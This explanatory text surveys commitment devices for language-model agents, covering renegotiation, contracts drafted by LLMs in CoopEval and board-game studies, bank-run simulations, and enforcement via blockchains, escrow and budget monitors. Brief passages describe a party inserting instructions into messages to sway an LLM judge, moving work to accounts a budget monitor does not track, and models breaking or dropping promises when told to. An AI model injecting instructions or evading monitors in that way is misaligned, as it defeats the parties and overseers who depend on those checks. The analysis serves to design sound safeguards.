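In a renegotiation, all parties to an agreement consent to replace it with another. A binding agreement only prevents one party from switching off the device alone, so it can still allow everyone to change the terms together. In the turn-taking game, the agent that owes a turn would like to cancel, but the other would refuse unless it received something at least as good, so re-evaluation by one agent can't undo the deal.

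Renegotiation can also release the courier from a binding contract. After a breakdown, delivery would leave the courier with −20 and the customer with 4. The courier would therefore pay anything below 20 to cancel, and the customer would accept anything above 4. If they split the gain evenly, the courier pays 12. The courier then expects to gain nothing from signing at a price of 10, and expects a loss if the customer can demand more than 12. This is the hold-up problem again, and an exit price prevents it by setting the cancellation payment before anything goes wrong.

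The option to renegotiate can weaken threats. After a defection in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, both agents would prefer to return to cooperation and get −1 instead of punishing each other and getting −2. Suppose they do so immediately with probability $r$, and otherwise defect for ever. The discount factor needed to deter the first defection rises from 1/2 to

$$\frac{1}{2-r}.$$

If they forgive half the time, it is 2/3. If they always forgive, no discount factor below 1 is enough.

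One solution is to choose a punishment that the injured agent does not want to cancel. The defector could cooperate for one round while the injured agent defects, and then both cooperate again. The injured agent gets 0 in that round, which is better than the −1 it would get by forgiving at once. The defector accepts its −3 because refusing would only postpone the punishment. Both the original cooperation and this punishment are self-enforcing if $\gamma$ is at least 1/2.

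Release by consent also requires an agent to know whose consent counts. *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (2026) tested language models in scripted workplace chats. Smaller models kept their promises even after the person they had promised released them. Larger models, and models that reasoned before answering, dropped promises when anyone directly told them to. When a bystander reinstated a promise, nearly all the models obeyed. With such agents, a third party could cancel an agreement that both parties wanted to keep, so the commitment device should check consent instead of leaving that to the agents.

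### How often to reconsider

An agent working alone must also choose whether to keep or reconsider its own plans. According to *Empty Commitments*, research on software agents first treated commitment as persistence in an intention, and only later as a relation between agents. Persistence saves planning time, but an agent that never reconsiders may pursue a goal that no longer exists.

In 1991, David Kinny and Michael Georgeff studied this trade-off in Tileworld, a simulated grid where opportunities to score appear and vanish. They compared bold agents, which finished a plan before making another, with cautious ones, which reconsidered after every action. Bold agents did better when the world changed slowly, and cautious agents did better when it changed quickly.

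A simple calculation shows why. Suppose each review costs $c$, the world makes the current plan obsolete with probability $p$ per step, and following an obsolete plan loses $L$ per step. If the agent reviews its plan every $k$ steps and changes are rare, an obsolete plan survives for about $k/2$ steps, so the average cost per step is roughly

$$\frac{c}{k} + \frac{pLk}{2}.$$

The cost is lowest at $k = \sqrt{2c/(pL)}$. With $c = L = 1$ and $p = 0.02$, the agent should reconsider every 10 steps. If changes become four times as common, it should reconsider every 5 steps.

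This calculation leaves out how abandoning an agreed plan can harm a partner that has relied on it. When an agent reviews the plan therefore matters as well as how often. In the turn-taking game, an agent that can leave after any step will leave when it owes a turn, so its partner will refuse to start. If both agents can leave only after each completed pair of turns, neither can take a benefit and then skip the turn it owes, and they can still stop when the game changes.

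## Agreements written by language-model agents

In most of the experiments so far, designers decided what an agreement could contain. The agents picked an action or the size of a payment, and the simulator had an exact rule for applying their choice. Language models can write the terms themselves, which makes many more agreements possible, including some that no designer thought of. But the terms can be vague. If one agent promises to help another near the goal, a commitment device can't turn that promise into a mask or a payment until someone decides what counts as help.

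### From a draft to its execution

An agreement that agents write themselves goes through up to five steps, and each can fail in its own way.

1. One or more agents draft terms. A draft can overlook a situation, get a fact wrong or set a payment too low to change anyone's behaviour.
2. If there are several drafts, the group chooses one. Agents that each insist on their own draft may end up with no agreement, even if any of the drafts would have helped them all.
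3. Each party accepts or refuses, and can misjudge what the draft is worth to it.
4. A judge interprets the terms, deciding whether they cover what has happened. The judge can be a program, a person or another language model, and vague wording gives it more room for error.
5. The commitment device executes the terms. It fails if a party has nothing left to hand over, or if the device doesn't control what the party promised.

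Wyse and colleagues reproduce a negotiation from their board game in which two copies of GPT-4.1 made several mistakes before signing an agreement. Although each agent had the map and a list of the chips both players needed, Red's first draft offered Blue a red chip for a blue square. Blue identified the mistake, but then claimed that it could reach the goal alone, which was impossible on that board. Red accepted the claim and added a green chip to its offer. Blue had also asked for a red chip for the goal, which was green, and had overlooked a red square on the way. It caught both errors only when it checked the next draft. If it had signed that draft, it would have needed more help to finish.

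### Contracts with one number to fill in

An earlier paper, *Get It Cooperating* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2024), avoided most of these problems by fixing the form of the contract. Its GPT-4 agents could set only the amount that a party must transfer for defecting, contributing too little or picking apples from a sparse patch. In each round, a randomly chosen agent could propose an amount and the others voted on it. Code then carried out the transfers.

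| Game | Total reward without contracts | Total reward with contracts |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 20 | 60 |
| Public goods | 60 | 84 |
| Harvest | 10.32 | 13.72 |

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the agents settled on mutual cooperation after about one round. In the public goods game, they reached full contributions in 80% of runs. In one run, an agent refused the contracts and contributed nothing, and the others copied it until nobody used contracts. Contracts made the apples in Harvest last an average of 18 rounds instead of 13. The samples were small, with ten runs of each of the two simpler games and five of each version of Harvest.

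The acceptance rule is unclear. Yan and colleagues describe consent as unanimous, but in their sample prompt for the public goods game, a majority is enough. Under a majority rule, some agents could have paid transfers they had voted against.

Yan and colleagues also let agents in Harvest choose their contract partners and decide how many rounds a contract would last. The agents did worse the more terms they had to decide, although the researchers had expected this freedom to raise rewards. A language model has to predict what each contract would lead to, though it doesn't have to try contracts one by one as a reinforcement learner does.

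### Drafting and voting in CoopEval

In *CoopEval*, the agents do more of the drafting. Each player drafts a contract that sets payments between the players based on their actions. The players then vote by approving as many drafts as they like. The draft with the most votes wins, with ties broken at random. Finally, each player accepts or rejects the winning contract and chooses its move in the game.

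Without the vote, players choosing among similar drafts could all want a contract and still pick different ones. The vote doesn't protect a player from a popular draft that would hurt it, so the separate decision to accept still matters.

The benchmark uses four one-shot social dilemmas:

- In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. A lone defector gets 3 and its partner gets 0.
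- In the Traveller's Dilemma, two sellers each choose a price from 2 to 5. If the prices match, each seller gets that price. Otherwise the cheaper seller gets its own price plus 2, and the other gets the cheaper price minus 2. Each wants to undercut the other, which drives both prices down to 2.
- In the Trust Game, player 1 decides whether to invest more money with player 2, who decides at the same time whether to share the returns. Each gets 10 if both cooperate and 4 if neither does. If only player 1 cooperates, player 2 gets 20 and player 1 gets nothing.
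- The public goods game has three players and multiplies the pool by 1.5.

The researchers compared contracts with three other mechanisms. Under repetition, the same players meet again with probability 0.8 after each round and can see the last three rounds. Under reputation, players change partners every round but see their new partner's recent record. A fuller version also shows the records of that partner's earlier partners. Under mediation, players draft mediators and vote on them, then decide whether to let the winning mediator choose their moves.

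Six models played in every possible combination, each instructed to maximise its own points. They were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning, GPT-4o and a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model. The table shows each model's average payoff across the four games, scaled so that 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates.

| Mechanism | All models | Claude | Gemini, reasoning | Gemini, no reasoning | GPT-5.2 | GPT-4o | Qwen |
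|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.14 | −0.13 | 0.09 |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| Reputation | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.40 |
| Reputation, fuller record | 0.23 | 0.27 | 0.15 | 0.09 | 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.32 |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 0.56 | 1.06 | 1.14 | 0.83 | 0.45 | 0.78 |

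Without a mechanism, all the models except GPT-4o defected almost every time. Reputation helped least, and models were less likely to cooperate with a partner that had just cooperated than with one that had no record.

Contracts had the highest average, but their lead over mediation came almost entirely from the public goods game, where contracts scored 0.88 and mediators 0.47 on the same scale. In each of the other three games, the two mechanisms were within 0.05. GPT-4o and Qwen often declined to hand over their moves to a mediator, and a group of three is more likely than a pair to include one of them.

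Both versions of Gemini scored above 1 under contracts, meaning they earned more than they would have if everyone had cooperated. This was possible because contracts move reward between players. Claude lost reward under some of these contracts. In the public goods game, it averaged 0.85 points with contracts, less than the 1 point each player gets when nobody contributes. The result varied widely, so a few bad contracts may explain the low average, but it shows that a capable model can agree to terms that leave it worse off. The researchers describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice" under contracts.

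The quality of the drafts depended on the game. In the public goods game, 94% of them made cooperation a best choice whatever the others did, and in the Prisoner's Dilemma 81% did. In the Trust Game, Claude's drafts succeeded 83% of the time and the other models' drafts 50% to 67%. The payoffs there are asymmetric, so the drafter has to work out a separate penalty for each player. Player 2 must lose at least 10 for keeping the returns, and player 1 must lose at least 4 for holding back its investment. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a payment of 1 is enough for both players.

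In most of the games, at least one contract won every player's approval 70% to 90% of the time, and players accepted the winning contract even more often. One competent drafter can therefore help the whole group, as long as the others can recognise a good contract.

The researchers also simulated a population in which better-scoring models gradually became more common. Average payoffs rose to at least 0.99 of the cooperative level under repetition, mediation and contracts, but fell to 0.02 without a mechanism. This makes it less likely that the cooperation depended on naive models that more successful ones would displace. But the simulation changed only how common each model was and did not train the models further, so it can't show whether they would keep cooperating after reward-seeking training.

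Contracts produced the lowest average payoff of any mechanism in the stag hunt, a baseline game in which cooperation is already an equilibrium. The average was 4.33 out of 5 with contracts and at least 4.7 with every other mechanism. GPT-4o and Qwen gained little or nothing from contracts, perhaps because drafting payments complicated a simple problem.

*CoopEval* tests how agents draft, vote on and accept contracts, but the contracts are easy to interpret. Each one attaches payments to labelled actions, and the program always has a record of which action each player took.

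### Code or plain language

Wyse and colleagues tested interpretation directly by having the same models write contracts in two forms. In their board game, players give up a coloured chip for each square they enter. A player that reaches the goal earns 20 points plus 5 for each chip left, while one that doesn't reach it scores nothing.

Players could still make unenforced promises to cover each other's moves, but before the first move they also had up to eight turns to negotiate a binding contract. In the code version, a language model acting as judge turned the conversation into a list showing, for each square, who would supply which chip for whom. Both players had to approve the list. The program then transferred the chips, and a player that couldn't supply the chips it owed scored zero.

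In the plain-language version, which had no such list, the judge reread the whole negotiation whenever a player wanted to move onto a square and decided whether the agreement covered that square. If it did, the program transferred the chip. In a third version, also written in code, each player promised to give the other between 0 and 20 of its own points if it reached the goal.

| Contract | Joint reward, share of maximum | Both players finished | Contract accepted |
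|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77% | 60% | – |
| Code, covering squares | 89% | 79% | 80% |
| Plain language, covering squares | 75% | 57% | 87% |
| Code, sharing points | 78% | 62% | 92% |

The players accepted plain-language contracts more often than code contracts for the same kind of promise, but gained nothing from them on average. On boards where each player needed two chips from the other, both players finished in 46% of games with plain-language contracts, 61% with no contract, and 79% with code contracts.

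The judge doesn't seem to have caused this gap. Wyse and colleagues found only three mistakes among 1,155 moves that it approved. That count excludes moves the judge wrongly refused, but the two kinds of contract covered about the same number of squares, 2.6 per game, so wrongful refusals are unlikely to explain the whole gap.

The agents' reliance on the contract is a better explanation. They needed four covered squares between them, so 2.6 wasn't enough and they had to make further deals during play. They accepted 1.4 such deals per game with code contracts but only 0.7 with plain-language contracts. When agents turned down a trade, they cited the existing contract as a reason 94% of the time under plain language and 74% under code. A list of squares probably makes it easier to see what is missing, whereas a long conversation can leave both sides thinking they have settled everything.

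Contracts also affected how the players shared the gains. On some boards, Red could reach the goal alone but Blue needed Red's help. Code contracts covering squares raised Blue's reward by 68% and left Red's about the same. Red could have demanded a better deal, but in 49% of these contracts each player covered the same number of squares.

When the players bargained over points instead, they often reached very unequal deals. In one example, Blue promised Red 18 points for its help, and Red promised nothing in return. Copies of GPT-4.1 playing Red secured a net 12.9 points when the players could see each other's situation, compared with 5.1 when they couldn't. Red also benefited from always opening the negotiation, getting about 60% of the points even on boards where neither side had an advantage.

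Enforcement mattered most when an agent had an unreliable partner. In one test, Qwen-3-30B went first against GPT-4.1 on boards where each needed the other. Without a contract, Qwen kept 6 of its 102 promises to cover moves, while GPT-4.1 kept 34 of 43. Qwen averaged 51.5 points and GPT-4.1 averaged 3.2. Code contracts raised Qwen's average to 65.2 and GPT-4.1's to 48.5.

Most of these results come from one run per board, and the plain-language results were the least stable. When Wyse and colleagues repeated GPT-4.1's games five times, the share of games in which both players finished varied by 10 percentage points with plain-language contracts and by no more than about 3 with code contracts. The ranking of contract types stayed the same.

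### Commitments in a bank run

In these board games and matrix games, a payment or a kept promise doesn't alter the rules of the game. Financial agreements often do change the situation, since a bank that promises bonuses to its depositors also takes on more debt. Fu, Xu and Ren (2026), in *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents*, tested commitments in three simulations of this kind:

- In a bank run, fifteen depositors decide over twelve rounds whether to withdraw. The bank pays from its cash and then by selling assets at a discount, so each withdrawal weakens it.
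- In a debt rollover, eight creditors decide whether to renew their loans to a borrower whose own assets pay out later.
- In crowdfunding, fifteen investors can each pledge one unit to a project that needs fourteen.

Unlike the Prisoner's Dilemma, these games reward an agent for cooperating when enough others do. A depositor who stays until the end receives 1.114 for each unit if the bank survives. But depositors who expect others to withdraw may rush to do so first.

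The researchers tested three kinds of commitment. In paid commitments, the bank, borrower or founder offers to pay agents that promise not to leave. In central agreements, the same party asks for this promise without offering payment, and signers can leave after one round's notice. In coalitions, the depositors, creditors or investors organise themselves and see what other members have committed. The simulator locks the funds of any agent with an active commitment, much as a mask would.

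Seven models each played five games under every condition, with copies of a single model filling all the roles in each game. The table shows how many of the 35 games in each cell succeeded, meaning that the bank survived, the borrower paid its debts or the project launched.

| Simulation | No commitments | Paid | Central agreement | Coalition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank run | 8 | 19 | 25 | 26 |
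| Debt rollover | 6 | 18 | 22 | 20 |
| Crowdfunding | 27 | 34 | 30 | 30 |

Binding commitments helped on average in all three settings, although no single kind was always best. Results differed greatly between models. With Claude Sonnet, the bank failed in every game without commitments and survived in every game with coalitions, whereas with GPT-terra it failed in all five games under both conditions.

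Paying for commitments worked less well in the bank run and the debt rollover. Fu and colleagues point out that promised compensation counts as a debt, so a bank weakens its finances by offering it. The bank also pays only if it survives, which makes the offer less attractive to depositors who fear it will fail. Offers of payment secured an average of 8.9 units of deposits, compared with 11.9 for coalitions. Coalition members also had more information about one another, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference came from payment alone.

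Commitments also reassured agents that hadn't signed anything. In the bank-run game, depositors outside a coalition estimated their chance of withdrawing at about 20% in each round. Without any commitments, that estimate rose toward 53%. Games in which agents committed more than 45% of the funds within the first three rounds succeeded 82% of the time, compared with 37% when they committed 10% or less. Some of this gap may arise because models willing to commit early are also less likely to panic.

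The study gives clearer evidence for the benefits of enforcement than for the benefits of drafting. Agents could decide whether to commit and, under paid commitments, how much to offer, but the researchers had written the terms in advance and the simulator applied them without having to interpret them.

### Enforcement outside a simulator

A simulator can serve as a commitment device because it records every move and controls everything the agents own. Agreements outside a simulator need another device, and each candidate can monitor and control only part of what matters to the agreement.

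| Device | What it can observe | What it can compel | How a party could manipulate it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program on a blockchain | Balances and transactions on the ledger, and outside events only through a data feed | Transfers of assets that the parties have locked in the program | Exploit a coding error or corrupt the data feed |
| Escrow | Evidence from the parties or an inspector | Release or return of whatever the escrow holder has in its keeping | Fake the evidence or bribe the holder |
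| Budget monitor | Computing use, tool calls and time on the accounts it tracks | A halt before the agent's next action | Move work to accounts it doesn't track |
| People and firms behind the agents | Records and outcomes, mostly after the event | Compensation, changes to the agent or its shutdown | Hide who runs the agent or leave the responsible firm with few assets |

A blockchain is a ledger that many computers maintain together, and some blockchains can run programs that move assets once certain conditions hold. Such a program could enforce the two-step exchange, in which agent A gives up 1 so that B gains 3, and B should then do the same for A. Before A gives, B locks a deposit of 1.5 in the program. If B reciprocates, it gets the deposit back and ends with 2. If it doesn't, A gets the deposit and B ends with 1.5, so B reciprocates.

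This works well if the gifts are themselves payments on the ledger. If B instead owes A a research report, the program can't check whether the report is any good and has to rely on someone's verdict. Suppose B can buy a false verdict for 0.5. B then keeps the gift, recovers its deposit and ends with 2.5. A larger deposit wouldn't help, because B gets all of it back. The verdict is safe only if corrupting it costs more than the 1 that B saves by cheating.

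With escrow, a third party holds money or goods until the parties meet the terms. If both sides owe something that can change hands, the holder can collect both items and release them together, so neither side has to go first and trust the other. A human holder can also interpret vague terms. But the parties have to trust the holder not to keep the goods or favour one side.

A language model could interpret the terms for an escrow holder or a blockchain program, as the judge did in the board game. That judge read the whole negotiation, so a dishonest party could insert instructions to the judge in its messages. The low error rate that Wyse and colleagues report comes from ordinary games, so it is weak evidence of how well such a judge would resist deliberate attacks. If the judge read only a short list of terms that both parties had approved, an attacker would have fewer opportunities to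 insert instructions.

Enforcing a budget limit requires less interpretation. *Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) describes contracts that state an agent's task, its permitted tools, its budget and time limit, what counts as success, and when it must stop. A monitor outside the agent adds up what the agent has used after every action and halts it when it reaches a limit, so enforcement doesn't depend on the agent's cooperation. If the agent hires other agents, their combined budgets can't exceed its own.

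Language models process text in units called tokens, and the monitor receives a call's token count only after the call ends. It can block the next call but can't stop a call midway, even if that call exceeds the agent's budget. In one of 50 trials with a team of research agents, an agent with a budget of 40,000 tokens had used 56,000 when the monitor halted it.

Ye and Tan also had agents write and revise code for 70 programming problems. With a contract, agents had a budget of 50,000 tokens, at most three rounds of revision, and updates on their usage. Without one, they had no token limit and up to six rounds. Contracts cut average use from 34,606 tokens to 3,461. The number of solved problems fell from 42 to 37, but the difference was not statistically significant. Average use under the contract was far below the token limit, so the savings probably came mostly from the cap on revisions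 and the usage updates, and little from halting agents that reached the limit.

Halting an agent limits the damage it can do but can't make it keep a promise. If a monitor stops B after A has given, A is still left with −1. A dishonest partner could also exploit the limit by dragging out a negotiation until the other agent runs out of budget. A budget monitor is therefore more useful to an agent's owner than to the other parties, unless those parties also have a claim on something the agent or its owner would lose.

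Ye and Tan note that language-model agents often exist for only one task, so there may be no agent left to punish after a breach. They assign responsibility to whoever allocated the work. The person or firm that owns an agent usually outlasts it and has money and a reputation to lose. The owner can also compensate the injured party, which halting the agent can't do.

But an owner's backing protects the other side only if that side can find the owner and collect from it. Someone who runs agents through a firm with no assets has little to lose from a breach, just like an agent with an empty account. Before agent A relies on agent B's promise, it needs to know who owns B, whether the owner authorized B to sign, and how much the owner could pay if B broke the agreement.
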